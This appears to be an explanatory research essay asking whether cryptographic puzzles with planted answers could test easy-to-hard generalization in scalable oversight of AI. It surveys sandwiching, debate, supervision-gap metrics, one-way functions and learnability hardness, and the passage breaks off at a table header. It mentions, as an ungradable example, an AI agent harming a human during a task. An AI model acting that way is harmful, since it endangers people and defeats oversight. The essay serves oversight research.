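# Do cryptographic puzzles resemble the hard tasks that AI oversight must handle?

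## Why researchers want hard problems with known answers

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to judge or train AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe the problem as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. Language models learn much of their behaviour from human judgments. A person compares two answers and marks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to give answers of that kind. This works as long as the person can tell which answer is better.

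Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human supervision would stop working there, because no reviewer could reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. No reviewer could therefore label it for training. Supervision may fail well before that point. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) points out that even the best human experts know only one narrow field. A cardiologist, for example, can rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has. A question that crosses several fields may have no qualified judge.

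Proposed remedies include debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and AI critics that point out flaws for a human to confirm. These are still mostly research proposals. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

Another response is to leave the hard tasks unlabelled, train on easier ones where the labels are good, and hope that the skill carries over. Researchers use the term easy-to-hard generalization for performance on hard problems by a model that was trained or prompted only on easy ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, studied it with competition mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty. Their models learned from worked solutions at levels 1 to 3 and were then tested on levels 4 and 5, for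 which the training material included questions but no solutions. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, suggest that this can work because a large language model has already learned from a great deal of text before it is trained on a particular task. Easy examples may draw out knowledge that it also needs for the hard ones. Researchers disagree about how well skills transfer. Hase and colleagues found strong transfer, while Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found that it was often limited.

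### The missing answer key

Whichever approach is used, somebody has to check that it worked, but nobody can grade the tasks that matter most. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024), an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, describes the difficulty as a yes-or-no question that has a true answer the experimenter cannot find out. One of his examples is whether a human came to harm at any point during a long series of actions by an AI agent.

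Researchers have measured progress in two main ways, and Leike expects both to stop working. The first is to try something and see what happens, such as running a piece of code. This doesn't work for the question about harm, since nobody wants to run that test. The second is to pay someone who knows more. Bowman and colleagues based an experimental design called sandwiching on this second method. The researcher picks a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than specialists. Ordinary people then try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the specialists, who only mark the results at the end. A simplified trial used existing test answers in place of the specialists. On both exam questions and timed reading comprehension, people who chatted with a model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points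 higher than they did unaided.

The sandwiching design works only while some experts are still more capable than the model at the task. Burns and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in a footnote, where they note that they scored their models against true labels, which will not exist for tasks that only superhuman models can do. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) state that if nobody can evaluate performance on the hard task, nobody can directly measure whether easy-to-hard training has carried over to it.

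Test designers face a similar problem. *UQ* (2025), a benchmark of questions that nobody had yet answered, notes that exam questions come with an answer key but become less like the questions people actually ask as their writers make them harder. Unsolved questions are hard and realistic but have no answer key.

### Choosing the answer first

Researchers can make a hard problem with a known answer by choosing the answer first and building the question around it. Such a problem, called a planted instance, loses some realism.

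A puzzle maker can multiply the primes 641 and 887, publish the product, 568,567, and challenge others to find the two primes. A solver who tries dividing by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) succeeds on the 116th attempt, whereas the maker did one multiplication. Neither the maker nor anyone else needs expertise in factoring to check the solver's answer, since multiplying the two numbers shows whether it is correct.

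A semiprime is the product of two primes, and factoring it gets harder as the primes get longer. Factoring one is a chore when the primes have three digits and a research project when they have 130, although a laptop can still produce a new semiprime of that size almost at once. RSA Laboratories, a company research group, began publishing large semiprimes as a public challenge in 1991. Six researchers factored the 250-digit one on 28 February 2020, according to LORIA's *Integer Factoring Records*. The 260-digit one was not factored until 2026, when Eric Lu announced its factors, and John D. Cook's *New RSA number factored* lists it as the largest in the series factored so far. Checking Lu's result took a single division, according to Scientific American.

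Cryptographic puzzles are close to what researchers who study easy-to-hard generalization want. One rule generates unlimited problems at every level of difficulty, all with correct labels.

Cryptography offers several other puzzles of this kind. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, so the maker can pick a text, publish its hash and ask for some text that produces it (a preimage). A block cipher scrambles data under a secret key, so the maker can pick the key, publish a few messages alongside their scrambled forms and ask for the key. In learning with errors, the maker picks a secret list of numbers, publishes many linear equations that the list almost satisfies, each off by a small random amount, and asks for the list. (The arithmetic wraps round at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock.)

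Without its errors, that last puzzle would be easy to solve. Mandrà, Munoz-Bauza and colleagues (2023) wanted planted problems for testing quantum computers and other optimisation hardware. In *Generating Hard Ising Instances With Planted Solutions Using Post-Quantum Cryptographic Protocols*, they review how earlier attempts went wrong. One technique used exact linear equations over bits, which defeat programs that search by small local improvements but can be solved quickly by eliminating one unknown at a time, as students learn to do in a first algebra course. Another glues together small problems with known solutions, but the joins are sometimes visible in the finished puzzle. A third borrowed an early encryption scheme that attackers had learned to break from its public key alone. Even without such a flaw, planting a solution can change a problem in a way that makes the solution easier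 to find.

So planting guarantees that a problem has a known answer, but its difficulty has to be established separately. Mandrà and colleagues based their hard problems on the McEliece scheme, an encryption method from 1978. It encodes a message with a public table of bits and then flips a fixed number of bits at random. Whoever holds the private key can find and undo the flips, while everybody else has to search for them. Cryptographers are interested in hard problems with known answers. Krzakala and Zdeborová (2009) noted in *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* that such problems make good one-way functions, which are quick to compute but which no efficient method can invert on more than a negligible share of random inputs.

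AI researchers already plant answers without using cryptography. *ASP-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can turn plain-language puzzles into logic programs, built many of its harder problems by generating a workable solution and then writing constraints around it. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) recommends doing the same in physics by starting from a model whose behaviour is known and then disguising it, for example by rewriting its equations in different coordinates. Leike's talk describes a variant for code review, in which someone inserts a bug into a program. Nobody knows how good the original program was, but the altered one is very probably worse, so it can be labelled as the worse of the two. He warns that the choice of flaws matters a lot and that natural-looking ones are hard to make, which applies to every planted problem.

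### Scoring the transfer

Experimenters who have the correct answers to hard problems can measure easy-to-hard generalization. Hase and colleagues do this with the "supervision gap recovered," which compares a model's scores on the same hard test under three conditions: without training on the task, after training on easy problems, and after training on hard problems with correct labels.

$$\text{Supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{easy-trained score} - \text{untrained score}}{\text{hard-trained score} - \text{untrained score}}$$

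In an invented example, a model solves 40% of the hard problems before training, 61% after training on easy problems and 70% after training on hard ones. Easy training gained 21 points and hard training gained 30, so easy training achieved 70% of the gain from hard training. This figure would be 100% if easy training helped as much as hard training, and 0% if it didn't help at all.

Burns and colleagues use a related measure, the performance gap recovered, for experiments in which a small model labels the training data for a large one. Its baseline is the small model's score. Hase and colleagues prefer the untrained large model as a baseline, because that model may already do much better than the small one, and its existing advantage would then look like an effect of the training. Sun and colleagues don't use either ratio, because they found that models trained only on easier problems sometimes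 beat models trained on the full range. This puts the ratio above 100%, although it is meant to measure a share.

Cryptographic puzzles can make the supervision gap recovered undefined or misleading. This follows from arithmetic rather than from a published experiment. The formula divides by the difference between the hard-trained and untrained scores, so if training on 260-digit semiprimes does not help a model factor others of that length, it divides by zero. A difference close to zero is worse, because the result can look meaningful. Suppose that, out of 10,000 test puzzles, the untrained model solves none, the easy-trained model one and the hard-trained model two, all by luck. The supervision gap recovered is then 50%. Anyone who runs such a test should therefore publish the three raw scores.

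### Stand-in or control

An experimenter might want a puzzle of this kind for either of two purposes, and they call for opposite expectations.

The puzzle stands in for a real task whose answers nobody can grade. The experimenter trains a model on easy puzzles, tests it on hard ones, and uses the result to predict how well training on easy chemistry or code review would carry over to hard cases. There is some theoretical encouragement for this, since factoring a semiprime fits very well with the view of AI's advantage over people in the scalable oversight literature. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that this literature mostly treats the advantage as computational, meaning that the system can work out answers that people could not compute for themselves, though they may be able to check a proof.

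This description may be wrong about real tasks. The objection is that a cryptographic puzzle is hard because there is nothing to learn that would make it easier, whereas a scientific problem is usually hard because people have not yet learned what would make it easier. If so, a failure to get from factoring small semiprimes to factoring large ones gives no reason to expect failure in chemistry. Lechner and colleagues come close to making this objection. They think an AI system's advantage probably lies in having learned facts about the universe that humans have not, and they doubt that any machine will solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems (a large family with no known fast general method). Where a program appears to do so, as AlphaFold does in predicting the shapes of proteins, they suspect that it has learned something about the particular cases nature produces. Their argument concerns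 worst cases, and a cryptographic puzzle is a random case. But cryptographers choose their random cases to leave no such regularity to learn, so the objection seems, if anything, stronger here.

Cryptographic puzzles also differ from many hard oversight tasks in how answers are judged. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. They think much of the danger comes from fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, whereas factoring is about as crisp as a task can be. They suggest using stand-ins with known answers, namely tasks that experts can judge but non-experts cannot, and finished research projects too recent to be in the model's training data, but they don't list cryptographic puzzles.

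The other purpose turns the objection into an asset. A negative control is a condition in which the studied effect cannot occur, so that any apparent effect reveals a fault in the experiment. A laboratory that tests samples for a virus also tests a tube of clean water, and if the water comes back positive, the staff go looking for contamination. A puzzle with nothing to learn could do the job of the water. Should a model trained on small semiprimes suddenly factor 260-digit ones, the first suspects would be a predictable random-number generator or a file name that gave the answer away. (A new factoring algorithm would be the more exciting explanation, and nobody has proved that one cannot exist.)

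Very little published work directly addresses the choice between these two uses. The relevant results come from cryptography, learning theory, experiments on neural networks and the literature on debate, mostly from researchers working on other questions. Combining these results takes some inference, and the first step is to define what it means for a problem to offer nothing to learn.

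## What it means for a problem to have no usable structure

Cryptographers define structurelessness indirectly, by what an efficient attacker fails to do, and leave open why it fails. An efficient attacker is any method that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, such as its square or cube. The method may make random choices. A chance of success is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over every such power as the problems get longer. The definitions therefore apply to families of ever longer problems and, strictly speaking, not to a single puzzle.

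### Hard to reverse, hard to tell from chance

The most basic object is the one-way function, quick to compute but hard to invert. If a puzzle maker draws $n$ random bits $x$ and publishes $f(x)$, every efficient attacker $A$ has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it:

$$\Pr_{x \sim U_n}\left[A(f(x)) \in f^{-1}(f(x))\right] < \text{negl}(n)$$

Here $U_n$ stands for $n$ fair coin flips and $f^{-1}(f(x))$ for the set of all inputs with that output, so the attacker need not find the maker's own. The probability runs over random inputs, which makes this a much stronger demand than NP-hardness, since an NP-hard problem may be hard only in rare cases. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use a stricter version still, in which the attacker may bring notes prepared in advance for each problem length, provided that they are not too long. (The weights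 of a trained neural network would count as notes of this kind.)

A pseudorandom generator $G$ stretches a short random seed of $k$ bits into a longer string of $n$ bits. No efficient test $D$ can tell the result from $n$ coin flips:

$$\left|\Pr_{s \sim U_k}[D(G(s)) = 1] - \Pr_{u \sim U_n}[D(u) = 1]\right| < \text{negl}(k)$$

The computer scientist Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that this definition is equivalent to saying that an efficient observer who has seen the string so far cannot guess its next bit noticeably better than by tossing a coin. The definition also covers programs that weren't designed as tests. Finzi and colleagues give the example of quicksort, a sorting program that makes random choices. If it ran measurably slower on pseudorandom bits than on truly random ones, timing it would distinguish the two, so it must run nearly as fast on both.

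A pseudorandom function does the same for a table too large to write down. A secret key $K$ selects a function $F_K$, and an observer may ask for its value at any inputs it likes. The answers look like those of a function $R$ picked at random from all possible functions:

$$\left|\Pr_{K}\left[D^{F_K} = 1\right] - \Pr_{R}\left[D^{R} = 1\right]\right| < \text{negl}(n)$$

The superscript means that $D$ can query the function without seeing how it works. Designers of block ciphers aim for roughly this behaviour. Jax, a popular machine learning library, produces its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with a block cipher, using the seed as the key.

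If any one of these objects exists, they all do. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) reviews the standard constructions that turn any one of them into the others. This means that if one-way functions exist, so do strings and tables in which an efficient observer finds no pattern.

### A single bit of the answer

A one-way function can still reveal much of its input. Given any one-way function $g$, we can define $f(x, y) = (g(x), y)$, where $x$ and $y$ have the same length. Recovering the whole input is infeasible, so $f$ is also one-way, but half of the input appears in the output. A model trained on such puzzles could get a lot of partial credit by copying $y$.

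A hard-core bit rules this out for one chosen fact about the answer. It is a yes-or-no fact $h(x)$ that is easy to compute from $x$ but that no efficient attacker can guess from $f(x)$ with more than a negligible edge over chance:

$$\Pr_{x \sim U_n}\left[A(f(x)) = h(x)\right] \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \text{negl}(n)$$

No single fact about $x$ is hard to guess from the output of every one-way function, because a designer could publish that fact next to $g(x)$. In 1989 Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin solved this problem by choosing the fact at random. The maker publishes $f(x)$ together with a random string $r$ of the same length as $x$. The question is whether the number of positions at which $x$ and $r$ both have a 1 is odd. With $x = 1011$ and $r = 0110$ there is one such position, so the answer is yes. If one-way functions exist, then so do functions with hard-core bits (Srinivasan and Nekriach,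 2023, *Proof of Goldreich-Levin Theorem*).

The proof shows that anyone who could guess this bit could recover all of $x$. If the guesser is always right, an attacker can set $r$ to a string with a single 1, in position $i$, and get back the $i$-th bit of $x$, so $n$ such questions give the whole answer. If the guesser is right for only 90% of the strings $r$, the attacker asks about a random $r$, then about the same string with position $i$ flipped. When both guesses are right, which happens at least 80% of the time, they differ exactly when the $i$-th bit of $x$ is 1. A majority vote over many random strings then gives the correct bit with high probability. Goldreich and Levin proved that $x$ can be recovered even when the guesser is right only slightly more than half the time.

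### Whether some instances are easier than others

A hard family of puzzles may contain easy members, which would make it difficult for an experimenter to label puzzles by difficulty. Some families prevent this at fixed parameters because they are random self-reducible, which means that a method that solves a sizable fraction of the instances can be adapted to solve all of them.

The discrete logarithm problem shows how a solver can turn any instance into a random one. Given a public prime $p$ and base $g$, the task is to find the exponent $x$ from the remainder when $g^x$ is divided by $p$. With $p = 11$ and $g = 2$, for example, a solver might need the $x$ for which $2^x$ leaves remainder 7. If her method fails on 7, she can pick a random exponent, say 5, and multiply 7 by $2^5$, which leaves remainder 4. If her method then finds that 4 is $2^2$, she knows that $x + 5$ must equal 2, up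 to a multiple of 10, because the remainders of powers of 2 repeat every 10 exponents here. So $x$ is 7, and indeed $2^7 = 128$ leaves remainder 7. The new instance is uniformly random whatever the original was, so a method that solves one instance in a hundred will solve any given instance after about a hundred tries, and each proposed answer is easy to check.

Messages encrypted with RSA, the best-known public-key scheme, have the same property as long as the semiprime and the public exponent stay fixed, because multiplying the encrypted message by a suitable random number multiplies the decrypted message by a known factor. Learning with errors also has this property. A solver can add a random list of numbers to the unknown secret by adjusting the right-hand side of each equation, so a method that works for a fair share of random secrets works for every secret, given enough equations for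 repeated attempts.

Nobody knows how to disguise a given semiprime, such as 568,567 (641 × 887), as a random semiprime of the same length whose factors would reveal the original ones. Some semiprimes are much easier to factor than others of the same length. When the two primes lie very close together, a search that starts near the square root finds them almost at once, though random 130-digit primes practically never lie that close.

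Hash functions and block ciphers have no known self-reduction either, but for a more encouraging reason. The disguise in a self-reduction works only because simple arithmetic connects each instance to all the others, and that connection is a kind of structure. Designers of these functions and ciphers try to leave no such connections. Without them, nobody can prove that the instances are equally hard.

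### Planting a hard problem takes a one-way function

Planted instances are closely tied to these definitions. If an efficient program generates problems with correct, checkable answers, and no efficient solver can solve more than a negligible share of them, then the program can be used to build a one-way function. Impagliazzo (1995) gives the argument in a few lines in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*.

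The program turns random bits $r$ into a problem and an answer. Let $f(r)$ be the problem alone. This function is quick to compute because the program is. Suppose an efficient attacker could invert $f$. Given a problem, the attacker would find random bits $r'$ from which the program produces that problem, run the program on $r'$, and read off the answer. It might not be the maker's answer, but it would be correct, so the checker would accept it. The attacker would have solved the problem efficiently, which contradicts the assumption. So no efficient attacker can invert $f$, which means $f$ is one-way.

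Conversely, anyone with a one-way function $f$ can create a hard problem with a known solution by picking $x$, publishing $f(x)$ and asking for any input that produces it. *Average-case Complexity Through the Lens of Interactive Puzzles* (Pass and Venkitasubramaniam, 2020) therefore treats the existence of one-way functions as equivalent to the ability to efficiently sample hard problems along with their solutions.

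Hard problems might exist without any way to do this. Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, any of which could be ours. In each, he imagined that Professor Grouse wants to humiliate his pupil, the young Gauss, with a problem the boy cannot solve.

- In Algorithmica, every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve, and Grouse has no chance.
- In Heuristica, hard instances exist, but finding one is itself so laborious that Grouse might need a week to think up something that would occupy Gauss for more than a day.
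- In Pessiland, Grouse can easily produce problems that defeat Gauss, but he cannot solve them either, so the humiliation is incomplete.
- In Minicrypt, one-way functions exist, and Impagliazzo lets the professor win at last, because he can pose a hard problem with the answer in his pocket.
- Cryptomania adds public-key cryptography, with which strangers can agree on a secret over an open line.

Pessiland is the important case here because its inhabitants could fill a benchmark with hard problems but could not supply the answers. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam proved that if the hard problems are hard at all sufficiently large sizes, then either one-way functions exist or there are hard problems of a type in which every instance has a solution, as every finite game has a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone). Pessiland has no one-way functions,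 so its inhabitants could choose hard problems that are certain to have solutions, but knowing that a solution exists would not help them grade answers.

The proof implies, though this is an inference and not a published finding, that anyone who efficiently plants answers in problems no efficient solver can solve is doing cryptography, whatever the problems look like. For example, a program that inserted bugs no efficient reviewer could find would be a one-way function. The inserted bugs in Leike's example and the planted logic puzzles of *ASP-Bench* only have to be hard for the people or models taking the test, and the proof does not apply to such problems. Oversight researchers can therefore plant problems that can be solved with a learnable insight, as long as they accept that some efficient solver could solve them.

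The proof also assumes that making the problem takes little work. It therefore doesn't apply to the finished but recent research projects that Bowkis and colleagues suggest using, because their answers took somebody months or years to find. Such projects supply hard problems with known answers even in Pessiland, though only a limited number.

### How much an observer could learn

So far "nothing to learn" has meant that attackers fail. Finzi and colleagues propose a way to measure how much an observer with a given amount of computing time can learn from a body of data.

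Imagine sending a dataset $X$ to a colleague in as few bits as possible. The message has two parts. The first is a program $P$ that assigns a probability to every possible dataset and runs within a time limit $T$. The second is the data itself, in a code based on those probabilities, which takes $\log_2 1/P(X)$ bits. A longer program may capture more regularities and so shorten the second part. The best program $P^*$ minimises the expected total:

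$$P^* = \underset{P \in \mathcal{P}_T}{\arg\min}\left\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

Here $|P|$ is the program's length in bits and $\mathcal{P}_T$ is the set of programs that meet the time limit. Epiplexity, $S_T(X)$, is the length of the best program and measures structure. Time-bounded entropy, $H_T(X)$, is the expected length of the second part and measures what remains unpredictable to an observer with that much time. A string that just repeats 01 scores low on both. Coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, since the best program just assigns the same probability to every string. The best program for English text is much longer, because grammar, spelling and facts about the world all help to predict the next word.

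Pseudorandom strings are the telling case. They come from a short program, so one might expect them to count as highly structured. Finzi and colleagues prove the opposite in their Theorem 9. For a generator that stretches $k$ random bits to $n$, where $n$ is polynomial in $k$ and no efficient test can tell the output from coin flips by a margin greater than $\varepsilon(k)$,

$$n - 2 - n\varepsilon(k) < H_{\text{Poly}}(G(U_k)) \le n + c$$

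$$S_{\text{Poly}}(G(U_k)) \le c + n\varepsilon(k)$$

where $c$ is a constant that does not depend on $n$. To a polynomial-time observer, the string has nearly the maximum possible entropy and nearly constant epiplexity.

Suppose a generator stretches a 128-bit seed to a million bits. In Claude Shannon's information theory, which ignores computing time, the output contains at most 128 bits of information, because the seed determines all of it. To an efficient observer without the seed, the output has about a million bits of apparent randomness and almost no structure. If the margin $\varepsilon$ were $2^{-40}$, the term $n\varepsilon$ would be about a millionth of a bit. At a margin of one in a thousand it would be 1,000 bits, so a slightly flawed generator could leave room for real structure. These figures only illustrate the theorem, which is asymptotic and covers generators whose seeds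 grow without limit. At a fixed size of 128 bits, trying all $2^{128}$ seeds takes a fixed, though enormous, number of steps, and the theorem does not rule out a shortcut.

The proof uses any successful model as a test for telling pseudorandom strings from random ones. To save $t$ bits on a string, a model has to give it a probability of at least $2^{-(n-t)}$. Probabilities sum to one, so the model can do this for at most $2^{n-t}$ of the $2^n$ possible strings, and a truly random string is among them with a chance of at most $2^{-t}$. If pseudorandom strings were among them much more often, the model could be used to distinguish the two, which no efficient method can do. Summing over all values of $t$ gives an expected saving of at most $1 + n\varepsilon(k)$ bits, which is too little to offset the length of a long program.

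The definition of epiplexity could mislead an experimenter because it depends on which short, fast program exists, not on whether anyone could find that program from the data. In Theorem 9 the seed is fresh and random, so no program can contain it in advance. But if a million puzzles all use the same secret key, the best program may have the key written into it, and the key then counts as structure even though no efficient learner could extract it. Finzi and colleagues use fixed keys to prove that data of growing epiplexity exist. They mention that the definition could be restricted to models that a given training procedure can reach, which would be closer to what an experimenter wants to know.

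The time-bounded entropy of a puzzle and its answer depends on which one the observer is given. Finzi and colleagues consider a one-way permutation, a one-way function that shuffles the $n$-bit strings so that each puzzle has exactly one answer. Anyone can compute the puzzle from the answer, so the puzzle's time-bounded entropy given the answer is constant. The answer's time-bounded entropy given the puzzle eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of $\log n$ as $n$ grows. An observer with unlimited time would have no uncertainty in either direction.

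### Degrees of structure

The definitions above are all-or-nothing, but real puzzles differ in how much structure a clever attacker can exploit. *Structure vs Combinatorics in Computational Complexity* (Barak, 2013) loosely divides computational problems into unstructured ones and structured, typically algebraic ones. An unstructured problem gives an algorithm little to exploit, so it tends to be either very easy, and solvable by a general method such as step-by-step improvement, or very hard, with no method much faster than exhaustive search. Structured problems tend to fall in between, and specialised methods work surprisingly well on them.

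His standard example of an unstructured problem is satisfiability (SAT), the task of finding true-or-false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true. When a random formula has few constraints per variable, its solutions sit close together, and a program can reach them through a series of small improvements. Past a certain number of constraints per variable, the solutions split into a vast number of separate clusters, and no known efficient method finds a solution. A method learned on formulas with few constraints per variable would therefore stop working on formulas with many.

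Factoring is Barak's main example of structure. Trial division, which tries each prime in turn, could have needed around $10^{122}$ attempts on the 250-digit semiprime that researchers factored in 2020. A 128-bit cipher key has only about $3 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, yet nobody can search through them all. The semiprime was easier despite its larger search space because factoring has a good shortcut, the number field sieve. For an $n$-bit number, trial division takes about $2^{n/2}$ steps, while the sieve takes about $2^{n^{1/3}}$, ignoring smaller factors in the exponent. Shor's algorithm would be far faster still on a large enough quantum computer.

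Barak doubts that the sieve is the fastest possible factoring algorithm. Reducing the $n^{1/3}$ in the exponent of its running time to $n^{1/6}$ would shock him much less than a comparable advance on SAT. He is cautious because of what happened with the discrete logarithm in a certain class of number systems (fields of small characteristic). The best algorithms for that problem long had the same $n^{1/3}$ in the exponent as factoring, until algorithms published in 2013 reduced the running time almost to polynomial.

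Barak classifies attacks on block ciphers and hash functions as unstructured problems. Lattice problems, which include learning with errors, are harder to classify. The versions useful for public-key encryption appear to have some algebraic or at least geometric structure. Even so, the known attacks on them, though faster than trying every secret, take exponential time for the usual settings. Barak suspects that the structure is no coincidence, since every well-studied public-key scheme relies on a structured problem.

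| Puzzle | Best known attack on an ordinary computer | Can a solver disguise one instance as a random other? |
|---|---|---|
| Key of a good block cipher | Little better than trying every key | No known way |
| Preimage of a good hash function | Little better than trying every input | No known way |
| Learning with errors | Exponential, but better than trying every secret | Yes, across secrets |
| Factoring a semiprime | Far better than trial division | No known way across semiprimes |
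| Discrete logarithm, small characteristic | Almost polynomial | Yes, within one system |

Factoring, the most familiar cryptographic puzzle, is therefore a poor example of a hard problem without usable structure. An experimenter who wants puzzles with as little learnable structure as possible would do better with a hash function or a block cipher. Even then, the only evidence that no shortcut exists is that many skilled people have failed to find one, and researchers have sometimes found shortcuts after years of review. Barak writes that he knows of no good formal way to draw his line, so it cannot be used to prove that a puzzle lacks structure either.

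Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked answers have no efficient general solution. That question has been open for more than fifty years, and proving that P differs from NP might not be enough to show that one-way functions exist. According to the survey *Average-Case Complexity*, whether they can be based on that assumption alone is another long-standing open question. Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* quotes the cryptographer Yuval Ishai as saying that most of his colleagues believe we live in Minicrypt or Cryptomania, the hypothetical worlds where one-way functions exist, but expect no proof soon. The same article describes a result by Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass that connects the existence of one-way functions to the difficulty of finding structure. They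 studied the task of finding the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a set time. If that task is easy for typical strings, secure cryptography is impossible, and if it is hard, one-way functions exist.

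## Why practice on easy instances should not help with structureless hard ones

Suppose one-way functions exist and an experimenter has built hard puzzles from them. A model trained on easy versions should then fail on the hard ones, but it could fail for several reasons, and the test score can be equally bad in each case. The model may be unable to learn the rule behind the labels. It may have learned the right rule but lack the computing time to carry it out. Or its training method may miss a rule that another method would find quickly.

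### Labels made with a secret key

In a test of yes-or-no questions, the experimenter draws a random 128-bit key $K$ and labels each hard item $x$ with a single bit, $F_K(x)$, where $F$ is a pseudorandom function. The easy items follow a visible rule, such as whether the first bit is 1, so their labels reveal nothing about the key. A model trained only on the easy items will therefore do no better than chance on the hard ones. An efficient learner trained on correctly labeled hard items also gains only a negligible advantage over chance on new ones, however many it studies.

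The proof turns a successful learner into a distinguisher, a test that tells a pseudorandom function from a truly random one. By definition, no efficient distinguisher exists. Goldberg and colleagues give the argument for any edge over guessing that is not negligible, such as that of a learner that predicts 51% of new labels correctly. An attacker has a black box that contains either $F_K$ with a random key or a function picked at random from all possible functions. To find out which, the attacker proceeds as follows.

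1. Pick a random item $x'$, get its label from the box, and set both aside.
2. Pick many more random items, get their labels from the box, and train the learner on them.
3. Ask the learner to predict the label of $x'$.
4. Answer "pseudorandom" if the prediction matches the label, and "random" if it does not.

If the box contains $F_K$, the learner is in the situation where it is right 51% of the time. If the box contains a random function, the label of $x'$ is a coin toss independent of the other labels, so the learner is right 50% of the time, unless $x'$ was among the training items. With 128-bit items and a billion examples, the chance of that is about 3 in $10^{30}$. The attacker therefore answers "pseudorandom" about one percentage point more often when that is the truth. No efficient attacker can maintain even a one-point advantage as the keys get longer, so no efficient learner can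 maintain 51% accuracy.

The argument applies to any learner, including neural networks of every design, as long as training and prediction take a feasible amount of time. It also covers a learner that chooses which training items to have labelled, because the attacker can pass those requests on to the box. Most training data consist of examples that the learner did not choose. If those examples are random, the argument needs only a weak pseudorandom function. *Distributional PAC-Learning from Nisan's Natural Proofs* (2023) defines this as a function that is hard to distinguish from a random one for observers who see its values only at random inputs.

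The examples do contain enough information to identify the rule. A standard bound covers learners with unlimited time, which can search through all candidate rules for one that fits the data. If $\ell$ bits are enough to describe any candidate, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the rule they find will be wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of new items, provided that the number of examples $m$ satisfies

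$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ell \ln 2 + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

For a 128-bit key, with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 1%, this comes to about 9,300 examples. A learner with unlimited time could try all $2^{128}$ keys on them and keep one that fits, but an efficient learner might still do no better than guessing, even with billions of examples.

### Correct labels that teach nothing

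This result dates to the 1984 paper in which Leslie Valiant defined what became known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A PAC learner sees random labelled examples of an unknown rule and must, with high probability, produce a rule that is wrong on only a small share of new examples from the same source. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali had just introduced pseudorandom functions, and Valiant noted that these functions were computationally hard to learn, as Servedio recounts in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025).

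PAC learning guarantees apply only when the training and test data come from the same distribution, so they don't cover training on easy problems and testing on hard ones. Pseudorandom labels are a more severe obstacle because they prevent learning even when the training and test items are of the same kind.

Michael Kearns and Valiant later made a similar argument about public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. In a toy version of RSA, the public number is 55 (5 × 11), and the sender encrypts a message by cubing it and taking the remainder after division by 55. The message 7 becomes 13, the remainder of $7^3 = 343$. The holder of the private key knows the factors 5 and 11 and can use them to work out the decryption exponent, 27. Raising 13 to the 27th power and taking the remainder gives back 7.

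An eavesdropper can't do this with numbers of realistic length, but she can encrypt messages of her own. Each one gives her a labelled example of decryption, such as that 13 decrypts to 7. She can make millions of these examples, all correct and as hard as the messages she intercepts. If a model could learn to decrypt from them, the encryption would be insecure.

Her examples are planted instances, because she chooses each answer before she has the question. Cryptographic puzzles first attracted oversight researchers because they offer an unlimited supply of correct labels. Kearns and Valiant's argument implies that, if the encryption is secure, these labels are useless as training data for decryption, though they can still be used to score a test.

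Later work brought learning and cryptography closer together. In 1993 Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton showed that private-key encryption is insecure exactly when an average-case version of PAC learning is easy, as Goldberg and Kabanets recount in *Witness Encryption and NP-hardness of Learning* (2025). Oliveira and Santhanam (2016), in *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness*, proved that a typical family of circuits either contains pseudorandom functions or can be learned, but not both. (Their learner may take sub-exponential time and may be tailored to each input length.)

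Machine learning still works very well in practice. Goldberg and colleagues see no contradiction, because the hardness results concern learners that can handle every rule a reasonably small circuit can compute. Nobody has shown that the algorithms in use can do that. A learner may do very well on the rules people care about and still fail against a good cipher.

### The right rule and too little time

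In other puzzles, such as the search for a cipher key, the solver must find a secret string of bits and can check each guess. Every puzzle has a new secret. A model that practises on 10-bit secrets might learn to try every candidate until one passes the check.

This rule is correct for secrets of any length. If the puzzle has no shortcut, it is also about the best possible rule, so the model has nothing left to learn. But the model will still fail on long secrets. If it can make $10^{12}$ different guesses per puzzle, its chance of success is $10^{12}$ divided by the number of possible secrets.

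| Length of secret | Possible secrets | Chance of success |
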